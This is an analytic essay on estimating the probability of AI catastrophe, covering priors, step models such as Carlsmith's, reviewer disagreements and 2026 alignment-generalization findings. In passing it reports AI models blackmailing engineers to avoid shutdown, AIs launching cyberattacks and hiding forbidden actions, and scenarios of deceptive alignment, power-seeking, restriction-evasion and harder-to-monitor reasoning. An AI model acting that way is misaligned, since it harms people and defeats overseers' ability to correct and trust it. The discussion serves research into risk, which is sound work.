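If the evidence barely changes the odds, the result depends on the odds people start with. A common rule for setting them is to favour simple theories. Algorithmic information theory, the mathematical study of the shortest computer programs that can describe things, makes this rule exact. A reasoner writes each theory as a program and halves its starting probability for every extra bit of length. But the length, and therefore the starting probability, depends on the programming language. A language with a ready-made term for deceptive alignment, in which an AI behaves well in training only so that it can pursue some other goal later, can describe an AI catastrophe very briefly but may need a long program to describe how institutions would prevent one. In another language, the reverse may be true.

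The author argues that these differences need not cancel out when a reasoner averages over many theories, because a small difference in length can dominate the average. Suppose one group of theories puts the risk at 90% and another puts it at 1%. If the high-risk group is three bits shorter, it gets odds of 8 to 1 and the average risk is 80%. If it is three bits longer, its odds are 1 to 8 and the average is 11%. With a ten-bit difference, the averages are 90% and 1%. Three bits is less than a computer normally uses to store one letter. Moderate theories would steady the average only if the change of language didn't lengthen or shorten them too.

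However, a fixed program can translate one language into the other, so no theory can be longer in one of them by more than the length of the translator. The author mentions this limit to show that P(doom) cannot be arbitrary, but it also undermines the claim that perfect reasoners would never agree. It guarantees that neither reasoner gives zero probability to anything the other considers possible, which is the condition Blackwell and Dubins needed to prove that opinions merge. With an unending stream of shared data, these reasoners would eventually agree about AI as well. The essay's mathematics can show only that agreement might come too late to be useful. That would still be a serious problem, but better evidence could bring agreement sooner.

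### How one finding can move people apart

The author also considers evidence that does change people's minds. Suppose an AI company releases a model that finds many zero-day exploits, which are ways to break into software through flaws its makers don't know about. People who hold the misalignment theory would raise their estimate of the risk, because the release shows that AI's abilities are growing faster than our ability to control them, while people who hold the institutional theory would lower theirs, because the release may be the warning that finally gets governments to act.

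This can happen even to two people who start out in complete agreement. In an example with invented numbers, Ana and Ben both think there is a 40% chance that AI's abilities will outrun human control, and a 50% chance of catastrophe if they do, so both put the risk at 20%. After the news, both raise the 40% to 60%. They also agree that a strong government response, which neither had expected before, would cut the 50% to 10%. But Ana gives such a response only a 10% chance, while Ben, who trusts governments more, gives it 80%. If AI outruns control, Ana now puts the chance of catastrophe at 46% (0.1 × 10% + 0.9 × 50%), and Ben puts it at 18% (0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 50%). Multiplying each by 60% raises Ana's estimate of the overall risk from 20% to about 28% and lowers Ben's to about 11%.

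| Risk of catastrophe | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Before the news | 20% | 20% |
| After the news | about 28% | about 11% |
| Later, if governments respond strongly | 6% | 6% |
| Later, if they do not | 30% | 30% |

The news had a likelihood ratio of about 1.5 for Ana and 0.5 for Ben, but their disagreement lasts only until they see what governments do. Real disputes are more complicated because people also disagree about whether regulation would help. Still, when a finding moves two people in opposite directions, they usually expect different things to happen next, and they can often check who was right.

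The example is also hard to reconcile with the claim that both theories predict the same present. If the exploits were equally probable whether or not a catastrophe was coming, the news should not have changed anyone's estimate of the risk. And if the theories were complete programs, perfect reasoners would always agree on which of two theories a finding favoured, because each program would give the finding a definite probability that they could all calculate. People react in opposite ways to vague ideas such as "AI goes wrong" because they fill in the details differently. A causal model would supply some of those details.

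How much the disputed findings matter depends on how common they are. The author models the gap between two people's opinions as a random walk, in which each finding moves them one step closer together or one step further apart. If they start ten steps apart and every finding brings them closer, they meet after ten findings. If 45% of findings push them apart, they need a hundred findings on average, and at 49% they need five hundred. If 60% push them apart, the chance that they ever meet is less than 2%.

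### Whether anyone could confirm a permanent loss

The author finds a separate problem in definitions of catastrophe that include a permanent loss of humanity's potential. A loss is permanent only if humanity never recovers from it. Nobody can confirm that by watching for a finite time, because recovery might begin after they stop.

To calculate the probability by simulation, researchers would have to run many possible futures and mark each one as a catastrophe or not. A program that does the marking must eventually stop and give an answer, so it will get some futures wrong. The difficulty is related to the halting problem, the proven fact that no general procedure can tell whether any given computer program will ever stop. The author also calculates that each time the researchers halve the error, they must add roughly one more bit to their definition of catastrophe. Data and computation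 cannot supply that bit, so the researchers have to choose it themselves, and two camps may choose differently.

The mathematics may be sound, but it matters less in practice than the author suggests. It doesn't apply to extinction by a given date, since researchers can stop a simulation in 2100 and count the survivors. For loss of control, both camps could agree to count any loss that lasts 500 years as permanent. They would misclassify only the futures in which people regain control after more than 500 years, and few people would call those a success. Asteroid researchers would have the same problem if they tried to calculate the probability of a permanent loss of human potential, but they use an energy threshold instead. Greaves's definition, which measures a catastrophe by the expected value it destroys, doesn't require waiting forever either, but it requires probabilities for the possible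 futures, which the two camps dispute.

### Whether ordinary evidence is enough

One reader commented on the essay that the world is already full of relevant evidence. People who argue about AI catastrophe appeal to facts about algorithms, economics and geopolitics, and their opponents answer with other facts. The reader argued that a perfect reasoner with endless patience ought to be able to settle the dispute, if necessary by simulating a million civilisations, atom by atom, as they build superintelligence. The reader also imagined aliens on a planet that no meteor has ever hit, and argued that if they saw one the size of the Moon approaching, they would surely know they were in danger.

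The author agreed about the aliens. The impact would be unprecedented, but they would understand how it worked from observing gravity and smaller objects. With AI, people disagree about the mechanism. Facts about algorithms and institutions can settle that disagreement only if the theories predict different facts, and a good theory of either kind will fit the facts we have. The reasoner running the simulation would have to consider every set of laws consistent with past observations, and unlimited computing power cannot supply observations that nobody has made. Even with a perfect simulation, the reasoner would still have to decide whether the final arrangement of atoms counted as doom.

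The reader has the better case on simulation. The two camps agree about how atoms behave but disagree about training, incentives and institutions, which a perfect reasoner could in principle work out from the atoms. Real people can't do that and have to rely on rough theories, so the author's argument applies better to them than to the perfect reasoners it was meant for.

A theory can also fit all the existing evidence without being credible. A theory that gravity will switch off next Tuesday fits every observation of asteroids ever made, but astronomers ignore it because nothing else they know gives them a reason to expect this. Similarly, someone who thinks well-behaved AI systems will later turn against humans needs a reason to expect the change. There may be good reasons, but they would be claims about how AI works, and some of those claims may have consequences we can test now.

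### What a formal model would need

Real people might still make progress with a simplified model. In *Extinction Risks from AI*, Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024) examine what such a model would have to include. They focus on what they call the weak version of "Extinction-level Goodhart's Law", the hypothesis that virtually any goal would lead to human extinction if an AI pursued it to the extreme. (Goodhart's law says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.) They take no position on whether the hypothesis is true, or on whether an AI could ever be powerful enough to make it matter.

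The argument for the hypothesis begins with the difficulty of stating what people want, since ideas such as "happy" and "alive" are hard to define in physical terms. An AI with a slightly wrong goal would have reason to disrupt the world, because it could use almost anything as a resource. Enough disruption would kill everyone, as people depend on their bodies and their environment. The AI might also kill people because they would object. Restrictions would not stop a sufficiently powerful AI. Kovarik and colleagues give the example of a robot ordered to stay inside a chalk circle. The robot could persuade a person to act for it, build a second robot, rub out the chalk, or use some trick its makers had not foreseen.

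They use a story about a rocket to explain how to test such an argument. Alice points her rocket straight at the Moon. Bob says it will miss, because the Moon will have moved before the rocket arrives. A model that leaves out the Moon's motion or its size cannot test Bob's argument, though the missing size is easier to overlook. The model can be wrong about much else. The Moon moves at about one kilometre a second and has a radius of about 1,700 kilometres, so a rocket aimed at its centre must arrive within roughly half an hour to hit it. If the journey takes three days, Bob's argument holds, and checking it does not require an accurate theory of gravity.

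Kovarik and colleagues apply the same method to extinction. For each claim in the argument, they identify something a model must contain to test that claim.

| Claim | What the model needs | A model without it |
|---|---|---|
| People cannot fully specify what they value | Concepts such as "human" and "harm" that depend on the details of the world | A game with two actions labelled "help" and "harm" |
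| An AI with the wrong goal will disrupt the world | A world that the AI can alter or take apart | Gather Town, a virtual conference venue full of inert objects |
| Extreme disruption will kill everyone | Outcomes that represent human extinction | A racing game in which the worst outcome is a boat crash |
| Restrictions will fail | Other agents that respond flexibly, an AI that can copy itself, restrictions the AI can physically reach, or surprises for its designer | A model of the Earth in the game Minecraft |

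A model needs only one of the four features in the last row, but its makers must also have tried to represent the real thing. For example, the rules of chess are a good model of chess but a poor model of medieval war.

For a proof, researchers also need a model simple enough to solve, meaning that a team of outstanding experts should be able to find the AI's best strategy, or something close to it, and prove that it is nearly the best. They can do this for simple decision problems and some forms of poker, but those models don't include a humanity that could be wiped out. The real world has every feature in the table, but nobody can solve it. Each feature seems to make a model harder to solve, so a model rich enough to test the argument may be too complicated for a proof. The alternative is to experiment with increasingly powerful AI, which could cause the catastrophe in question. Kovarik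 and colleagues therefore suggest that extinction by AI may be invisible to current scientific methods, whether or not the danger is real.

That conclusion depends on a very demanding standard. Engineers and climate scientists run simulations and compare the results with measurements, and they seldom prove that they have found the best possible strategy. Kovarik and colleagues accept that a model nobody can solve might still be useful for experiments. They also suggest dividing the problem into independent parts, each with a manageable model. For example, researchers can use systems that are not yet dangerous to study whether an AI that has learned to behave well in some situations will also behave well in others.

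### What the 2026 findings distinguish

People who study AI risk disagree about what training can achieve. The patch theory is that training removes only the particular misbehaviour researchers train against. The principle theory is that good training teaches an AI general principles that it will apply in new situations, and that this will still work in much stronger systems. The threshold theory is that training works until AI becomes too capable for people to check, and then fails.

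*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) gives evidence against the patch theory. In earlier tests, AI models from several companies had blackmailed fictional engineers to avoid being shut down. The researchers, at Anthropic, trained an older Claude model on about 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in very similar situations, but its rate of misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also showed the AI reasoning about ethics, the rate fell to about 3%, and to about 1% with a larger set. The team then tried quite different examples, in which a user faced a dilemma and the AI gave advice. Training on these worked as well as the larger set with about a twenty-eighth as much text, and the model also did better on a broader audit of its behaviour.

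They also suggested why the blackmail happened: when safety training doesn't cover a situation, the model falls back on what it learned from ordinary text, including science fiction about dangerous AI. In one sabotage test, the model misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, as this theory predicts. The team then trained models on documents about Anthropic's principles for Claude and on stories of AIs behaving well. The rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail.

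A related experiment shows that two systems can behave identically in one setting and differently in another. The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better* reports that a team led by Chloe Li taught two copies of a model the same preferences about cheese. One copy had first read documents that attributed the preferences to pro-American values, and the other had read documents that attributed them to affordability. The first copy went on to take pro-American positions on policy, while the second preferred accessible products in art and fashion. The researchers could not have told the copies apart by asking about cheese, and they knew what else to ask because they had a theory of what the documents would do.

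Other results are less encouraging. In *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, OpenAI trained one model on 230,000 documents about AIs that behave well and another on the same number about AIs that behave badly. The models gave different answers to questions that resembled the documents, but the difference mostly disappeared in more realistic conversations and tasks, and on one benchmark the model trained on bad examples behaved better. This doesn't directly contradict Kutasov and colleagues, because OpenAI used other documents and left out safety training. But Lindsey (2026), who works at Anthropic, writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Attempts to shape Claude's character have often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. All such results are harder to interpret when models suspect they are being tested,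 although OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models with better scores on one test still tended to behave better in real use.

These findings rule out the patch theory, if it means that good behaviour never carries over, and they also rule out the view that it carries over reliably. But the threshold theory is consistent with nearly all of them, because it makes the same predictions as the principle theory about systems that people can still check.

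Evan Hubinger, for example, called most current language models "pretty well aligned" in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) but said he was still very worried about future ones. He wrote this six months before *Teaching Claude Why*, so he was not making excuses for a failed prediction. He co-wrote that study with Jan Leike and others. Leike argues in Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* that researchers can improve their safeguards step by step as models develop. The study describes the alignment of superintelligent AI as an unsolved problem and leaves open whether its methods will keep working as models become more capable. Nobody knows when current techniques might break down, but even people who are optimistic about preventing malicious behaviour typically expect it to happen at some point, according to *Returning to ARC*.

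Bad behaviour can be just as hard to interpret. Lindsey reports that Claude and other AIs have launched cyberattacks on real people and systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. A pessimist can see this as an early sign of worse behaviour, and an optimist can point out that people caught the problems while they were still small enough to fix.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that someone considers the patch, principle and threshold theories equally probable. They put the risk of catastrophe at 80% if the patch theory is true, 2% if the principle theory is true and 50% if the threshold theory is true, for an overall risk of 44%. They then learn that good behaviour has carried over to a new situation, which they had considered 10% likely on the patch theory and 60% likely on each of the others. Their overall risk drops to 30%, and a second independent finding of the same kind brings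 it to 27%. But no number of these findings can bring it below 26%, the average of 2% and 50%. Someone who had initially thought the principle theory nine times as probable as the threshold theory would end up near 7%, and someone with the opposite opinion would end up near 45%. The evidence has ruled out the highest figures but left a wide range below them. This is called partial identification, and it is a more plausible account of AI risk than the claim that evidence cannot narrow the estimates at all.

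Evidence has changed some people's minds. In January 2026 David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his probability of human extinction by AI from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming no further progress on alignment. Transformer gives some reasons for the wider shift. Many researchers had thought they would have to solve alignment on the first try, but progress has come in small steps, and models have picked up a good understanding of human values from their training text. A pessimist can reply that understanding human values isn't the same as sharing them, and Yudkowsky still fears there won't be enough time to learn from mistakes.

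The camps sometimes move in the same direction. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI, published evidence that most neurons in large language models have one main job that people can understand. An OpenAI employee predicted that even Yudkowsky would have to lower his P(doom). In *I Can See Everything*, Zvi Mowshowitz says he thinks Yudkowsky did, but only slightly. Two people can both become more optimistic and still grow further apart. If an optimist went from 10% to 5% and a pessimist from 95% to 94%, the ratio between their odds would increase from 171 to nearly 300.

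The remaining dispute is mostly between the principle and threshold theories, and the best evidence would come from how results change as models get stronger. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) report in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* that fixes for ten kinds of misbehaviour still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. That is mildly encouraging, but people can still check models of that size. Less encouragingly, Lindsey notes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, which makes it harder to monitor. We would expect this under the threshold theory, but it isn't strong evidence that training will fail, since a model could keep good principles while its reasoning became harder to read.

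### Signs agreed in advance

The LessWrong essay proposes that the two sides agree on a warning sign before anyone sees it. They might agree, for instance, that an AI catastrophe could happen only after some AI had illegally acquired $100 million of computing resources on its own. They would also have to agree on whether seeing this should raise or lower their estimates of the risk. Otherwise it would divide them, as the exploits divided Ana and Ben. Forecasters have already tested what would change each side's mind about AI, but the essay calls for rival laboratories and commentators to agree on what a test result would mean before they run the test.

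Finding a sign that everyone accepts would be difficult, because a dangerous AI might not need to steal computing power if its owners had already given it enough. But if a good sign were found, years without it would also be evidence. Suppose the misalignment theory implies a 30% chance of such a theft in any year, and the institutional theory implies 3%. A year without one then has a likelihood ratio of 0.7/0.97, or about 0.72, and five such years would cut the odds on the misalignment theory about fivefold. However, the theory's supporters would have to commit to the 30%. If they say only that a theft will happen at some point before the catastrophe, five years without one would barely change the odds.

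## The view that the extinction argument can be modelled in steps

The economist Tyler Cowen complained in 2023 that people had discussed AI extinction seriously for about 20 years without producing a model of how it would happen. The usual way to build one is to split the scenario into steps, estimate the probability of each and multiply them, as Tokson suggested doing with his three steps. This method doesn't require a record of past extinctions or a proof about how superintelligent AI would behave, but people do have to agree on the steps and on how to estimate their probabilities.

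### Carlsmith's six steps

Joseph Carlsmith, then a researcher at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, made the best-known attempt to model the argument in steps in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). He considers AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy, hacking and persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans, and understand what they could gain from power over people. Carlsmith calls them APS systems (advanced, planning, strategically aware). He worries that such a system would seek power because power helps with almost any goal, and that humanity could permanently lose control as a result.

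The table shows his probabilities for each step happening by 2070, alongside two invented sets of inputs. Each probability is conditional on all the earlier steps having happened.

| Step | Carlsmith | Lower inputs | Higher inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. People can build APS systems at an acceptable cost | 65% | 40% | 90% |
| 2. They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 60% | 90% |
| 3. Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% | 20% | 60% |
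| 4. Some systems seek power in ways that cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 40% | 80% |
| 5. They permanently disempower nearly all of humanity | 40% | 20% | 70% |
| 6. This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 90% | 95% |
| All six | about 5% | about 0.35% | about 26% |

Few of the invented inputs would seem absurd to people who study AI, but the totals differ 75-fold. Steps 3 and 5 alone account for a roughly tenfold difference. When Carlsmith tried his own low and high inputs, the total ranged from about 1% to 40%. He also found that his main estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind.

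His reasons are more useful than his numbers because a reader who disagrees can say which judgement is wrong, which is much harder with a bare P(doom) of 5%. He gives step 3 only 40% partly because training might remove most of the tendency to seek power, even if nobody fully controls a system's goals. At step 4, he expects earlier, smaller accidents to serve as warnings, but doubts that every developer will be careful. At step 5, he points out that $1 trillion of damage is roughly six Hurricane Katrinas, which is far less than humans losing control.

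Carlsmith treats the 5% as a lower bound on the probability of a catastrophe caused by power-seeking AI, since one could happen even if some of the six premises were false. He would add a percentage point or two for those cases. He leaves out other dangers, such as people misusing AI that works as intended. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%, apparently without publishing new figures for the steps, so readers can't tell which of his judgements changed.

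The first two steps are the easiest to check, because people can watch what companies build. AI agents have improved greatly since 2021, and someone who now considers both steps certain but keeps Carlsmith's other figures will get an overall probability of about 10%. Evidence could bring people closer to agreement on these steps, but they disagree most about steps 3 and 5.

### Where the reviewers disagreed

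Open Philanthropy asked other researchers to review the argument and give their own probabilities. The reviewers included the philosopher David Thorstad, the AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel, and Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, who both forecast AI progress.

| Step | Thorstad | Garfinkel | Lifland | Kokotajlo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Feasible | 75% | 30% | 65% | 77% |
| 2. Incentives | 20% | 80% | 90% | 90% |
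| 3. Alignment much harder | 0.1% | 15% | 75% | 75% |
| 4. Great damage | 30% | 50% | 90% | 90% |
| 5. Disempowerment | 0.5% | 30% | 80% | 95% |
| 6. Catastrophe | 98% | 75% | 95% | 98% |
| Product of the six | 0.00002% | 0.4% | 30% | 44% |
| Reviewer's overall estimate | 0.00002% | 0.4% | 30% | 65% |

Thorstad's and Kokotajlo's overall probabilities differ by a factor of about two million, but they nearly agree on when APS systems will be feasible and on whether disempowerment would be a catastrophe. Most of the gap comes from steps 3 and 5, where their figures differ 750-fold and 190-fold, so discussing how soon powerful AI will arrive would do little to narrow it.

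In his review, Thorstad asked for a better argument for instrumental convergence, the thesis that AIs with very different goals would all tend to seek power. Four years later, in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, he argued that the case for catastrophe needs a strong version of this thesis and that none of the leading defences establishes one (Thorstad, 2026). Modelling the argument in steps helped to locate this dispute but did not resolve it. The dispute is about how goals lead to behaviour, so theory and experiments can both contribute to it.

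Another problem is that someone who estimates every step may still not accept the product. Kokotajlo's six figures multiply to 44%, but he put the overall risk at 65%. He suspected that long chains of this kind mislead people, and he also gave some weight to the opinions of others who were more pessimistic.

People can also agree on a final probability without having much evidence for it. Rohin Shah, who wrote the Alignment Newsletter, filled in the steps without looking at Carlsmith's numbers and got 3%, which he later thought should be about 4%, close to Carlsmith's 5%. But Shah and Carlsmith belonged to the same small field, and Carlsmith warned that the people he discussed AI risk with were heavily selected for worrying about it.

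The Modelling Transformative AI Risk (MTAIR) project turned Carlsmith's argument into an interactive model. A user can set the six probabilities with sliders, replace them with any reviewer's figures, or give each reviewer a weight. The model can also treat the reviewers' answers to each question as a sample from a wider range of opinion, fit a curve to them, and include that range when it multiplies the probabilities. In one version, about a tenth of the resulting opinions put the risk above 17%, and a twentieth above 27%. Users can then add more general considerations, such as how often past predictions about technology came true, and choose how much weight to give them.

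The model makes it easy to find out which disagreements matter. However, the curves describe what a few reviewers think, and a different group would produce different curves. Someone who thinks all the reviewers are wrong about step 3 will learn nothing about AI from an accurate plot of their estimates.

### How an average turned 10% into 1.6%

Alex Bates, a health economist, argued in *'Dissolving' AI Risk* (2022) that people who multiply single best guesses overlook the effect of their own uncertainty. Bates surveyed 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk, using steps adapted from Carlsmith's. Bates asked about the risk once somebody had invented artificial general intelligence, with no deadline, so the results aren't directly comparable with Carlsmith's 5%.

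Bates then simulated 5,000 possible worlds. For each world, a computer picked one respondent's answer to the first question at random, another's to the second, and so on, then multiplied the answers together. Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord had used this method to study why humans have found no sign of alien civilisations.

Low answers affect a product much more than high ones. Four steps at 60% and one at 10% give 1.3%. A sixth step at 100% cannot make up for the 10%, because it leaves the total at 1.3%. Many of the simulated worlds therefore had a low risk. About half were below 3%, while around one in 20 had a risk of 50% or more. Bates summarised them with a geometric mean, which again favours low values, and got 1.6%. (Bates averaged the odds and converted the result back to a probability.)

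Readers objected, correctly, that anyone making a decision needs the ordinary (arithmetic) mean, which was 9.65%. If one world in 20 has at least a 50% risk, those worlds alone add at least 2.5 percentage points to the overall probability, so it must be higher than 1.6%.

Bates compared the situation to buying a house in an area where some houses have bad wiring. Houses wired by an electrician called Smith have a 50% chance of catching fire each year, and the rest have a 1% chance. Suppose Smith wired 184 of the 1,000 houses in the area. About 92 of his houses and 8 of the others will burn down in a year, so a buyer who doesn't know who did the wiring faces a 10% risk. The geometric mean, calculated as Bates did, is about 2.3%, and an insurer who based premiums on that figure would soon go bankrupt.

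The example does support Bates's main point that people should pay attention to the whole range of possibilities. The buyer would gain a lot by finding out who wired the house, because the best decision at 1% is very different from the best one at 50%. Bates argued that funders should likewise try to find out whether the risk from AI is high or low, particularly by studying whether people could contain a misaligned system.

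But the analogy with houses is imperfect, because Smith really did wire some of them. The simulated worlds are combinations of different people's guesses, and nobody knows whether the real possibilities divide the same way. Two people might both answer 50%, one because they think survival depends on something close to a coin toss, and the other because they think alignment will be either very easy or nearly impossible and can't tell which. The survey records the same answer for both, even though finding out how hard alignment is would be extremely valuable to the second person and useless to the first.

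The random mixing also assumes that a person's answer to one question is unrelated to their answers to the others. For two uncertain steps *x* and *y*, the average of the product is

$$E[xy] = E[x]\,E[y] + \operatorname{cov}(x,y)$$

The last term, the covariance, is positive if people who give high answers to one question tend to give high answers to the other. Suppose half of a group answers 90% to both questions and the other half answers 10% to both. If we multiply each person's two answers together, the products average 41%. If we shuffle the answers as Bates did, the covariance disappears and the average falls to 25%. Bates acknowledged that correlations were a serious weakness of the method.

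The formula also shows that spreading out the inputs doesn't change the arithmetic mean if the steps are independent and the average for each step stays the same. Bates contrasted the 1.6%, which came from multiplying the steps and then averaging the odds, with 18.7%, which came from averaging the odds within each step and then multiplying. With arithmetic means, either order gives about 9.7%. So the apparent fall from 18.7% to 1.6% came from the choice of average, not from anything the respondents knew about AI.

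The result was also sensitive to a few extreme answers. When Bates removed outliers, including the lowest tenth of the estimates, the geometric mean rose to around 7%.

### Whether catastrophe or survival needs more to go right

Wide uncertainty about the input probabilities makes low-risk worlds common in Bates's simulation because a catastrophe requires every step to happen. Nate Soares, another of Carlsmith's reviewers, thought the argument should instead be that several things must go right for humanity to survive. In such a model, one low probability makes catastrophe nearly certain, so uncertainty makes high-risk worlds common.

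For somebody with no opinion about any of the steps, the estimate depends heavily on whether the steps are requirements for catastrophe or for survival. If there are six steps, each with a probability of 50%, the risk is about 1.6% when catastrophe requires all six and about 98.4% when survival does.

Soares expects many developers to work on powerful AI and thinks any one of them could cause a disaster. Controlling the first dangerous system would therefore still leave later ones to control. Lifland makes a related complaint in *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. He thinks Carlsmith's steps lead people to ask how humanity might avoid one catastrophe, when they should ask how it could reach a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely.

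There are also good reasons to resist Soares's version. People have survived other dangers, including the Cold War, without meeting a list of conditions set out in advance. A model that requires six particular successes leaves out the possibility that people survive by improvising. The right structure for the model depends on how many developers there are, how quickly AI improves and how well people respond to accidents, all of which the two sides already dispute.

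Carlsmith also restated his premises in positive terms and got about 5% again, as expected, because he adjusted the probabilities to describe the same possibilities. Wording alone cannot change a consistent person's answer, but it can affect which possibilities they remember to include.

### Survival stories

In *AI Survival Stories* (2025), Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne start with the threat and describe four ways humanity might survive it. In a technical plateau, scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful. In a cultural plateau, humanity bans the research. If neither happens, alignment may succeed, so that powerful AI has no goals that would lead it to destroy us. If alignment fails, oversight may allow people to detect and disable dangerous systems. Vredenburgh observes in *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle* (2025) that most debates,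 by contrast, assume humanity will survive and then look for ways it might not.

Although the starting point is different, the arithmetic is like Carlsmith's. Humanity is destroyed only if all four barriers fail:

$$P(D) = P(\neg T)\,P(\neg C\mid \neg T)\,P(\neg A\mid \neg T, \neg C)\,P(\neg O\mid \neg T, \neg C, \neg A)$$

*D* stands for destruction, and the other letters stand for the four barriers to it: the technical plateau, the cultural plateau, alignment and oversight. ¬ means "not", and | means "given that". If each barrier has a 50% chance of working after the earlier ones have failed, the risk of destruction is 6.25%.

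In *What are the odds?* (2025), the philosopher Marco Grossi says he thinks this is too simple, because people would probably use AI to oversee AI. If alignment has failed, they can't trust the overseeing AI. Suppose half of the ways oversight could succeed depend on aligned AI. The chance that oversight works then drops from 50% to 25%, and the risk rises to about 9.4%. If a third of the ways depend on aligned AI and another third on a successful research ban, the risk is about 10.4%.

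This shows how easily people can give the wrong number for the chance that oversight works given that everything else has failed. It doesn't refute the formula, which already uses that conditional chance. Carlsmith had the same concern about his own steps. It is hard to imagine a world where three safeguards have already failed and then judge the fourth as someone living there would.

The barriers may also affect one another in ways a single chain cannot represent. Grossi gives the example of a ban that delays powerful AI without preventing it. Research on controlling AI might stop in the meantime, leaving people less able to oversee the system when it arrives. A government using the model to choose a policy would have to change several probabilities at once.

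Grossi's most serious objection is that humanity might survive in a way that nobody has thought of. We could add a fifth barrier called "something else" and give it a 50% chance of saving us, which would halve the risk from 6.25% to about 3.1%. But if "something else" covered four separate ways to survive, each with a 50% chance, the risk would be only 0.39%. Grossi concludes that we can't state the risk without assuming something about the possibilities we have missed.

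The philosopher Leonard Dung has suggested one such possibility, which is that there may be many superhuman AIs and the aligned ones may restrain the others. In their responses to critics, Cappelen and colleagues accept this as a fifth survival story. They agree that their method in principle gives an upper bound on the risk, but they doubt that the bound is far too high. They compare it to estimating whether a friend will come to a party by considering illness, a better party and a cancelled babysitter. You might overlook a reason, but your friend probably won't stay away because of it.

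That approach makes sense for parties because we have all seen friends fail to turn up and learned why, but nobody has seen a civilisation survive superintelligent AI. Critics quickly found a fifth story, which gives some reason to expect a sixth.

Dung proposes combining an upper bound like this one with a lower bound from a model that starts with the causes of catastrophe. Carlsmith's model, which seems an obvious candidate for the lower bound, estimates a different risk. It covers disempowerment by 2070, while Cappelen and colleagues consider alignment failures over thousands of years and focus on the destruction of humanity. Even if the definitions matched, the true risk would be certain to lie between the two results only if the probabilities in both models were correct.

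### The chance that the model is wrong

Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg proposed a general way to allow for such errors in *Probing the Improbable* (2010), where they discussed arguments that a particle collider could not destroy the Earth. Let *X* be the catastrophe and *A* the claim that the argument about its probability is sound. Then

$$P(X) = P(X\mid A)\,P(A) + P(X\mid \neg A)\,P(\neg A)$$

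A risk model supplies only *P*(*X* | *A*), the probability if the argument is sound. Suppose someone puts the lower inputs into Carlsmith's six steps and gets 0.35%. They think there is a 10% chance that the steps are badly wrong, perhaps because they omit an important route to catastrophe, and that the risk would then be 20%. Their overall figure should be

$$0.9 \times 0.35\% + 0.1 \times 20\% \approx 2.3\%$$

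That is nearly seven times the calculated risk, and about 86% of it comes from the possibility that the calculation is wrong. If the same person had calculated 26% from the higher inputs, the same doubts would have lowered the answer only to about 25%.

Very low estimates are therefore the most sensitive to flaws in the argument. Thorstad's estimate is 0.00002%, or one in five million. A 1% chance that the argument has a serious flaw, with a 1% risk in that case, would add one in 10,000, which is 500 times his estimate. To keep his figure, he would have to be almost certain that the six steps capture the danger and that he has judged them correctly. He may have excellent reasons to think the risk is low, but multiplying six numbers can't justify that much confidence.

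The formula still depends on the kind of guess that Narayanan and Kapoor objected to, and people can change their guesses without any new evidence about AI. The blogger Liam Robins estimates his P(doom) from 11 claims, each of which would be a reason to reject the argument for doom, such as that AI progress will be slow or that alignment is solvable. In *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why* (2026), he reports that a year of new evidence raised the result of this calculation from 37.5% to 42.2%. But his final estimate rose from 3.38% to 17.42% because he changed how he corrected that result.

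In 2025 Robins reduced his model's result of 37.5% more than tenfold to allow for several general reasons for doubt. In 2026 he dropped most of these and took a weighted average, giving 60% of the weight to superforecasters, people with a measured record of unusually accurate short-range forecasts. The new method would have turned the 2025 result into about 15.5%, so around 12 of the 14 percentage points by which his final estimate rose came from the change of method and only two from the evidence. Robins acknowledges this and calls the 60% largely arbitrary. Someone who accepted every step of his model could still reach a very different number.

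### What people share when they share a model

In 2020 Simon Beard, Thomas Rowe and James Fox reviewed the methods researchers use to quantify existential hazards. They found that no method was best for every purpose, and complained that people often relied on poor applications of a method when better ones were available. The risk analyst Seth Baum replied that the easier methods tend to give worse results. Step models can be very easy to use, since anyone can set six sliders in a few minutes, but collecting the evidence to justify one setting could take years.

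MTAIR's developers hoped that the model would help opposing sides talk to each other. They cite the case of old oil platforms off Santa Barbara, California. Oil companies, environmental groups, fishermen and government agencies had argued for decades about how to dispose of them. After analysts introduced a model that set out the options, assumptions and objectives, 20 of the 22 organisations supported the same plan, and California's legislature wrote it into law.

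This is encouraging, but those organisations could agree on a plan without agreeing on the probability of every outcome. They also knew what an oil platform was and roughly what would happen if someone removed it. The steps in an AI model are much less clear, so two people may both answer 65% while imagining different events. At a workshop on the MTAIR model, participants noticed that an AI might take over through manipulation and economic pressure without first causing $1 trillion of damage. They also wondered whether money spent on defence should count towards that total. Step 3 also allows some developers to build safe systems while others build dangerous ones, so anyone estimating step 4 has to guess how well the safe systems would protect us.

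Not every reviewer accepted Carlsmith's list of steps, either. Soares combined several of them, and another reviewer left one blank. So even the structure is only partly shared, but it is still the most useful thing these models provide. It let Thorstad and Kokotajlo see that they disagreed mainly about alignment and disempowerment, and it lets anyone calculate how much changing one estimate would change the total. For example, raising step 3 from 40% to 60% would raise Carlsmith's total from 5.1% to 7.7%.

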